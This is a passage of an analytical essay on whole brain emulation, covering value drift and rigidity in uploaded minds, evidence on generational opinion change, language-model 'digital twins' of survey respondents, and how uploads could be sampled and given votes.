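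Four years may be too short to catch slow change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years, and found some lasting change on 297 of 428 items. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They think researchers should stop arguing about whether adults change and measure how much, using

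ω = V_change / (V_change + V_differences)

where V_change is the variance due to people's lasting changes during the survey and V_differences is the variance due to stable differences between them. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, the median ω was 9.4% and the highest was 26%. It was especially low for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties.

Edelmann and colleagues also found that, on more than 80% of the General Social Survey items, change mattered less among American college graduates than among other people. An uploading project that recruited mostly graduates would probably start with people less open to change than average.

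All these rates are per year of experience, and at the thousandfold speed that Hanson expects, an emulation would experience 100 decades in one calendar year. If each decade moved an emulation's attitude by 0.07 standard deviations in a random direction, the attitude would typically end the year about 0.7 standard deviations from where it started, since random steps partly cancel out (0.07 × √100 = 0.7). If every decade moved it in the same direction, it would end up 7 standard deviations away. So even an emulation as stubborn as any living adult could change a lot within a calendar year. Neither figure is a forecast, because even a 36-year survey can't show whether small changes keep adding up for a thousand years or people eventually drift back.

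### How societies change when adults mostly don't

If adults seldom change their minds, public opinion must change largely because old people die and younger people with different views replace them. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an extreme example. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. The share was 55% among those born before 1928 and 25% among the youngest adults. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, though opinion within each of those generations had hardly changed. On six of the eight issues The Economist examined, generational replacement had a larger effect than people changing their minds, and on average its effect was about twice as large.

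Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, studied 56 questions asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question they compared a model that predicts people's answers only from when they were born with one that also lets each generation change over time. They then calculated

τ = R² of the first model / R² of the second

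where R² is the share of the variation in answers that a model explains. When τ is near 1, allowing generations to change their minds adds almost nothing. They also asked 802 people how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Harder topics, which in most countries included abortion, euthanasia and suicide, tended to have a higher τ. The effect was modest, and most opinions had changed little in any case. Still, it suggests that if nobody died, the moral questions people least like to discuss would be among the slowest to change.

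Other evidence supports this. *Political socialisation in the UK* (2025) attributes a 30-year shift towards social liberalism in Britain mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. Novelists also seem to settle into their ways. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 and found that slightly more than half of the change over time fitted the succession of generations better than writers' responses to current events.

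Some researchers disagree. Tormos (2020), in *The Rhythm of Modernization*, argues that values in developed countries have changed much faster than generational replacement can explain. Many baby boomers went to church and held conservative moral views when young, but did neither in later life. *Generational Shifts and Gendered Divides* (2026) reports that in American Gallup polls from 2000 to 2024, shifts affecting all generations at once explained much of the change in opinion, while differences between generations played a limited part. Downey, in *You Would Choose Now*, found that both generational replacement and shifts within generations changed attitudes to race. In 1973 about 65% of Americans thought home sellers should be free to refuse buyers because of their race, but by 2024 fewer than 20% did. Support for gay marriage rose by about 30 percentage points within each generation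 in the 15 years after 2004.

Part of the disagreement may come from the method. In Kiley and Vaisey's equation, the constant α captures any shift that is the same for everyone, so a whole country could become more tolerant without raising φ. The American panels are therefore good evidence that adults' views seldom change much relative to one another, but weaker evidence that a generation's views can't shift together.

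### A society with few funerals

An extreme example shows how much a society of uploads might lose without generational replacement. Suppose someone had uploaded a representative sample of American adults in 1972, and the uploads never died or changed their minds about communist books. Each year they admitted one newcomer for every thousand members, and the newcomers were as tolerant as Americans were 47 years later. After t years, the newcomers' share of the population would be

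1 − 1 / 1.001ᵗ

which is less than 5% after 47 years. Support for the ban would have fallen from 42% to about 41%, and it would take almost 700 years to get halfway to a quarter.

Ethicists make a similar objection to extending human life. *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research*, in The Conversation, argues that people who lived extremely long lives would have to have fewer children to avoid overpopulation, and that the slower turnover could hold back moral progress. *How would society change if we cured aging* raises the same worry about science, which supposedly "advances one funeral at a time", but replies that curing ageing would at least provide more brains. That reply is weaker for uploads, because a million copies of one physicist would all have the same training. Making new copies from old files would be worse still, since each copy would start with the opinions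 the person held when scanned.

Each member of such a society might be free to reconsider their values, unlike Emma, whose makers locked hers in. But if people seldom do so, and the founders keep their votes and property, the effect on laws could be much the same.

The comparison with living adults has limits, though. As long as ordinary people keep having children, a project could keep scanning as many adults from later generations as it liked. No one knows how much of adults' resistance to changing their values comes from their brains ageing and how much from having the same friends, job and church for decades. An emulation's brain needn't age, and uploading would change nearly everything else about a person's life. Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes can still change permanently if circumstances change.

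An upload might also have less company than a living adult. A commenter on Mennen's post about uploads asked how very long stretches of subjective time in relative isolation would affect an emulation's mental health. Mennen doubted that this would be a problem, because foragers lived in small bands and a project that could run one emulation could soon run a small group. This is a reasonable answer about loneliness, but it leaves open whether and how the opinions of a dozen people would change if they talked mainly to each other for a thousand years.

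### Errors in the copying

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that emulation has a much higher potential for value drift than genetic methods do, because the emulation might be inaccurate. The structures beneath the brain's cortex are especially important to what people care about. They are also more varied than the cortex, so modeling them would take much more scientific work. Engineers in a hurry would copy as much as they could, then fill in the missing details by trial and error until the emulation worked.

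An emulation may work without having the original person's values. Suppose the scan doesn't show how strongly a man's attachment to his sister affects his choices. Engineers adjust the settings until the emulation talks sensibly, recognises her and does its job. Dozens of settings might pass, including some in which he remembers her birthday but wouldn't make even a small effort to help her.

A project could catch some errors by questioning the volunteer before the scan and the emulation afterwards, but it would have to allow for the way people's answers ordinarily change. About 11% of the Americans asked about abortion after rape gave a different answer two years later. On 100 yes-or-no questions of that kind, a perfect emulation might change about 11 answers. Twenty-five changes would be a bad sign, but no changes would also be suspicious, because the engineers might have built something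 that merely recites the volunteer's record. A questionnaire would not expose the brother, because he could say that he loves his sister and believe it.

Genetic enhancement avoids this problem because nobody has to fill in an enhanced child's brain by hand. The brain grows, and a family helps to shape it. Selecting for intelligence might shift the child's politics, and strong selection might shift them a lot, but the brain would still have developed as a whole. Benson-Tilsen's comparison therefore seems right for early emulations. It would become less convincing if scientists learned to model the deeper structures as well as the cortex, because an accurate copy should start with the volunteer's values, while a child never starts with its parents' values.

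### Improving uploads by trial and selection

Even a perfect copy of a person might change after uploading, because emulations could try to make themselves more intelligent. Mennen describes a method in which they repeatedly copy themselves with random changes and keep the best copy. Because scientists understand brains poorly, Mennen thinks it would be very hard to select for intelligence this way without causing significant value drift.

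Some invented numbers show how the drift could build up. Suppose each round tests 100 copies. A typical change raises or lowers a copy's IQ by one point and moves some attitude by 0.1 standard deviations, and none of the copies breaks. The best of 100 then gains about 2.5 points a round. If the effects on intelligence and on the attitude are unrelated, the attitude wanders at random and the typical drift after k rounds is 0.1 × √k. If the two effects correlate at r, selection also pushes the attitude the same way every time, which adds

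k × 2.51 × r × 0.1

standard deviations. The last column of the table uses a correlation of 0.3.

| Rounds | Gain in IQ | Typical random drift | Additional drift from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 points | 0.2 SD | 0.3 SD |
| 20 | 50 points | 0.45 SD | 1.5 SD |
| 100 | 250 points | 1 SD | 7.5 SD |

Random drift is a smaller problem than correlations that nobody notices in the first few rounds. Even one such correlation, affecting one attitude among hundreds, could eventually give the emulation views that no human has ever held.

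Mennen suggests two safeguards. One is to leave long gaps between rounds, so that the improved emulation has time to work out how to reduce further drift. The other is to stop early, when the emulation is somewhat more intelligent than any human but still has fairly human values, and have it work on making AI safe instead. In the table, stopping after four rounds would keep the drift small, but a gain of 10 points might not be enough to solve anything.

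Mennen also hopes that a modified emulation would at some point become able to improve itself without much further drift, possibly before its values had drifted too far. But it would then protect whatever values it had at that point. If they had already drifted by one standard deviation, its new skill would preserve that error, so drift could lead directly to lock-in.

Long gaps between rounds would also seem long only to the emulations. If each round included a subjective year of testing and reflection, 20 rounds would take about a week at a thousand times human speed. Human supervisors who were away that week could miss most of it. Mennen expects other fast emulations to supervise, which would work if they hadn't been through the same process.

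After every few rounds, the project could use the stored scan to start a fresh copy of the original person, show them what their successor had become, and let them stop the process. Otherwise the winner of each round would judge the next, and a series of changes that each looked acceptable could add up to something the original person would have hated. The copy might not understand a much cleverer successor's reasons, but could at least notice if the successor no longer cared about the original person's children.

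Both of Mennen's safeguards would fail if a rival carried on with quicker rounds. Mennen still thinks uploads would probably be safer than a superintelligent AI built from scratch. Such an AI would most likely produce either the best achievable future or human extinction, whereas an upload with partly corrupted values could easily produce something in between. But Mennen sees a slightly higher risk of outcomes worse than extinction with uploads, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

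### When rigidity or drift is likelier

For the first emulations, drift is a more likely failure than rigidity, because inaccurate copying could itself change people's values. Once engineers can copy people accurately, which failure is more likely depends mainly on whether emulations are free to alter themselves. If they aren't, and few newcomers join them, rigidity is more likely at ordinary speeds, especially on moral questions that people avoid discussing. At a thousand times human speed, even that is uncertain, because small changes would have much longer to build up.

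If emulations can alter themselves and have to compete for work, their values are much more likely to drift. An emulation that refused to change would lose its job to one that had gained 50 IQ points, regardless of what the altered emulation had lost in the process. Salamon and Shulman describe whole brain emulation as "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence*, and the description fits a society of such emulations.

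The most reliable way to prevent drift would also make values rigid. If a government banned alterations and restarted everyone from their original scans every few years, its citizens would never have more than a few years to change the opinions they were scanned with. A better compromise would be to let people learn but not edit themselves, and to keep adding newcomers who grew up later. But every country with emulations would have to enforce the ban on editing, because any that didn't would soon have the cleverest emulations. Without that cooperation, drift seems a greater danger than rigidity.

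## Copying a cross-section of the population

An uploading project could at least start with a broad range of values, whatever happens to them later, by trying to scan a cross-section of the public. Volunteers alone would be an unusual group. Nobody can test this approach with brains yet. The closest anyone has come is building software stand-ins for about a thousand ordinary Americans.

### A thousand interviews

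In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built each agent by giving a language model information about one person and telling it to imitate them. The model predicts a person's answers from what they have said about themselves and does not emulate their brain, so it is much like the diary model that Zanichelli and colleagues contrast with a true emulation. The study is therefore evidence about sampling and fidelity to stated attitudes, but not about whether a brain scan would capture what someone cares about.

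In the summer of 2024, a survey firm recruited 1,052 adults with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample came close to the targets for race and for the youngest adults but missed several others.

| Group | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school degree | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Women | 50.9% | 56.4% |
| Democrats | 27.0% | 35.3% |
| Southerners | 38.0% | 30.2% |
| Midwesterners | 20.9% | 26.8% |

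The sample missed its target most among the least educated, with about 24 people instead of the implied 112. Everyone took part online and in English, which probably contributed to the shortfall.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. Following the script of an earlier project, it asked them to tell their life stories and give their views on social issues, and it improvised follow-up questions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so that Park and colleagues could see how consistent they were.

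### How closely the agents matched people

Park and colleagues have since rerun the agents on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method reproduced a participant's original survey answers. No agent was given the answers it had to predict.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
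| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often report such results as a share of participants' own consistency. On that scale the interview agents score 87% (69.4 / 79.5) and the agents with both sources score 92%. This is too flattering for present purposes, because giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% while wiping out every difference of opinion in the sample. A better measure of how much individuality an agent captures is

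(agent's accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

which gives 5% for demographic facts, 50% for the interview and 67% for the interview and survey together. That is still a lot to learn from one conversation and a questionnaire.

The agents were much worse at predicting choices in games involving money. In one game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the average choice every time (0.28). Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Interviews made no difference to the agents' accuracy. If values include what people will give up money for, the agents captured participants' stated values better than the values they acted on.

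Accuracy varied modestly between groups. For agents with both sources, the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups were 5.2 percentage points apart, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered. The gap was 2.7 points by education and 2.6 by income. The gap by race was at most 3.6 points for any type of agent, and the gap by gender was less than one. Richer information narrowed most of the gaps but widened the one by religious attendance from 2.7 points to 3.9.

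A population of agents can be distorted even when each agent is a fair likeness of a person. The answers of the agents with both sources were 87% as spread out as people's. If an attitude follows a bell curve, that would cut the share of people with extreme views, more than two standard deviations from the average, from 4.6% to about 2.2%. These agents were also more partisan than the participants they were based on. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.38 among the agents and 0.26 among the participants. Emulations might be distorted in a similar way if engineers filled gaps in every scan with the same generic brain model.

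### Harder tests

Much of the later work is less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20. At that level, comparing two twins' answers would correctly identify which person held the stronger view about 56% of the time.

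Giving the twins hundreds of answers in addition to basic demographic facts did not significantly improve their accuracy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.748 with all the answers and 0.746 with demographics alone. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits.

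The twins' answers were also closer, on average, to those the language model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they imitated. The twins tended to be more trusting of others and more comfortable with technology than their originals. A thousand such twins would draw their values from a thousand different people and from one language model common to them all.

Park and colleagues checked whether their own agents had this problem. Agents with only demographic facts did, matching a generic agent 75% of the time and the actual person 61%. Agents with the interview and survey matched the person 73% of the time and the generic agent 64%. The newer model may partly explain the better result, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the average correlation above about 0.23. The questions are a likelier explanation, because answers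 to one standard survey question predict answers to the next much better than they predict how someone will react to something unfamiliar, and emulations would face many unfamiliar things.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports similar problems in tests by the Pew Research Center. Surveys of digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

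*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But it was tested on families of surveys it had seen in training. Predicting that older people are more religious than younger ones is also far easier than predicting how religious a particular pensioner is.

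*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the original headline result, 85% of participants' own consistency, concerned questionnaires and set tasks. Even a perfect score on such tests would not show whether an agent could fool the person's family or stay like the person over the years. For preserving values, the uncertainty about change over the years is the more serious gap.

### Sampling people for real uploads

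An uploading project could correct an unbalanced sample by making extra copies of underrepresented people. If it had scanned Park and colleagues' participants, it would need four or five times as many copies of each of the 24 people without a high-school degree as of each other participant to match their share of the population. This would reduce the effective number of founders only modestly, from 1,052 to about 800. But those 24 people would then have to represent more than a tenth of the population, and copying them would add no opinions that they didn't already hold.

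A truly random sample of 1,000 would be good enough for common opinions. If half the public supports something, the share in the sample will usually be within three percentage points of that. Small groups are the problem. The chance of missing a group completely is

(1 − s)ⁿ

where s is the group's share of the population and n is the size of the sample. With 1,000 people, the chance is 37% for a group of one in 1,000 and 90% for a group of one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 from the whole world would most likely include no Icelanders, and only about 40 Americans. To be 95% sure of including at least one member of a sect of one in 100,000, a project would have to scan about 300,000 people.

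### One upload, one vote

A fair sample wouldn't stay fair if employers later copied some founders far more than others, as Hanson expects. *3. Uploading*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a rule called "one upload, one vote" to stop this from deciding elections. Under this rule, votes belong to the original biological people. If someone dies in the scanning, their upload inherits their vote. Any copies the upload makes share that one vote, as does the original person if they survive.

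The post's case for the rule is based on fairness. Uploads would want what humans want, so they would resent being second-class citizens, and anyone who expected such treatment would refuse to be uploaded. But giving every copy a vote would let people win elections by buying computers.

Suppose a project uploads 1,000 people. One of them, Ana, copies herself until there are a million of her, while the other 999 make no copies.

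| | Every copy has a vote | One upload, one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 1,000,999 | 1,000 |
| Ana's share | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Effective number of founders, counted by votes | 1.002 | 1,000 |

Under the rule, each copy of Ana has a millionth of a vote. The post leaves open how the copies should divide their vote. If 600,000 support a law and 400,000 oppose it, equal shares give 0.6 of a vote in favour and 0.4 against. But if each opponent then makes one more copy of herself, the opponents will hold 57% of the copies' vote without having persuaded anyone. It would be better if a copy who duplicates herself split only her own share. The opponents would then keep 0.4 of a vote between them, however many of them there were.

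The post also has copies share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. This works much less well than sharing a vote, because a millionth of a right not to be tortured is no protection. Giving every copy full legal protection but only a share of one vote would avoid this problem and still stop Ana from outvoting everyone.

Votes are only one kind of power, though. Ana's clan would do nearly all the work, so it could halt the economy by striking. It could also fill the newspapers with its opinions, and perhaps the police force with its members. Because an upload need never die, Ana could still be voting in a thousand years.

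The post counts any sufficiently accurate simulation of a person as an upload, even one that a language model produces from statistical data. By that definition, a much more accurate version of one of Park and colleagues' agents would share a vote with the person it simulates. This would make a cross-section of the public cheap to copy, but if the agents still leaned towards the language model's opinions, the election result would too.

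### Who would enforce the rule

The record-keeping needed for enforcement seems manageable. A hidden copy of Ana gains no extra votes unless it can pass for someone else, so officials would mainly need a secure register linking each upload to its biological original. The hard part is making a clan of a million copies obey an election result it could easily ignore.

The post proposes a legal system run by a superhuman AI that is aligned with human interests and at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. It argues that uploads can't run it themselves, because someone can have human desires without caring about other people's, as Stalin did. The post therefore concludes that people have to solve AI alignment before uploading is safe.

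The post relies on a trustworthy superhuman AI as its enforcer, but a society that already had one would have little need of uploads as a safeguard.

One commenter suggested that troublesome uploads could be switched off or copied less often. This might work as long as biological people controlled the computers, but it would make the computers' owners more powerful than the voters. Another option is to limit any clan to, say, 1% of the police, the army and data centre staff. Ana's clan would then need allies to seize power. The limit would have to be in force before she made her copies, since afterwards she could probably block it.

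### Whether a diverse population could correct its members

In an online discussion of pursuing emulation as a safeguard against dangerous AI, one participant said that making emulated people smarter would show what human values become with more thought, and that if the culture stayed large and diverse, it could correct individuals who went astray. Another imagined uploading 1,000 engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people, and thought the decent majority could restrain any sociopaths among them.

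Copying a larger group does help against independent mistakes. If each upload independently has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that most of a group of five will go badly wrong is about 0.9%. For a group of 1,000, it is practically zero. But a larger group doesn't help if the mistakes have a common cause, as with the ten clones. An upgrade might, for example, make everyone who takes it slightly more callous. The thousand could protect themselves by upgrading a few members at a time and letting the others judge the results.

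A critic in the same discussion objected that changed values don't correct themselves, because people who now want something different have no reason to want the old things back. That seems right once most of the population has changed, but until then the unchanged majority still has the motive and the means to object.

If one upload in a population of 1,000 goes wrong and its copies double in number every day, they will outnumber the other 999 within ten days, so the others might not have much time to respond. A diverse population therefore needs limits on copying as well as on votes.

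It also needs to tolerate people who only seem to have gone astray, as opponents of the slave trade would have seemed to most English people in 1700. Majorities should be able to stop dangerous acts, but not to alter people who hold unpopular opinions.

### Who would still be missing

A random sample of adults leaves out children, who make up about three in ten people alive today. Scanning children while the process is fatal would be indefensible, and many of their values have not yet formed. A project could invite them when they grew up, but by then the first uploads might have made most of the important decisions.

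Future generations can't be sampled, so the best substitute is again to keep adding people as they come of age. If a project uploaded 1,000 people now and another 1,000 every 25 years, and nobody died, the first group would hold a fifth of the votes after a century. Adding new groups depends on people continuing to have and raise children outside the computers. The LessWrong post warns of a society in which biological life is just for "breeders", who upload themselves as soon as they can. Later samples would then consist of people who had grown up expecting to become software.

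People who refuse are even harder to represent, because random selection only determines who is invited. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) shows how few people accept even a harmless invitation. Pew selects its panel at random, and 86% of the members it approached in June 2026 answered the survey, but the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join or had since dropped out.

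If 3% of those invited agreed to be scanned, a project would have to invite about 33,000 people to scan 1,000. If only one in 10,000 agreed to a fatal scan, it would have to invite 10 million, and those who accepted would be about as self-selected as ordinary volunteers. Quotas would help only with traits that the project measured. For example, the project could keep sending invitations until it had enough Baptists, but they would be the Baptists who objected least to uploading.

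Forcing people to take part would give a better sample, but it would kill people who had said no. "One upload, one vote" treats refusers better, since it counts biological people whether or not anyone has scanned them. If 1,000 Americans became uploads and the other 260 million or so adults declined, those who declined would keep nearly all the votes. Whether those votes still had any effect would depend on who controlled the uploads' labour and the police.
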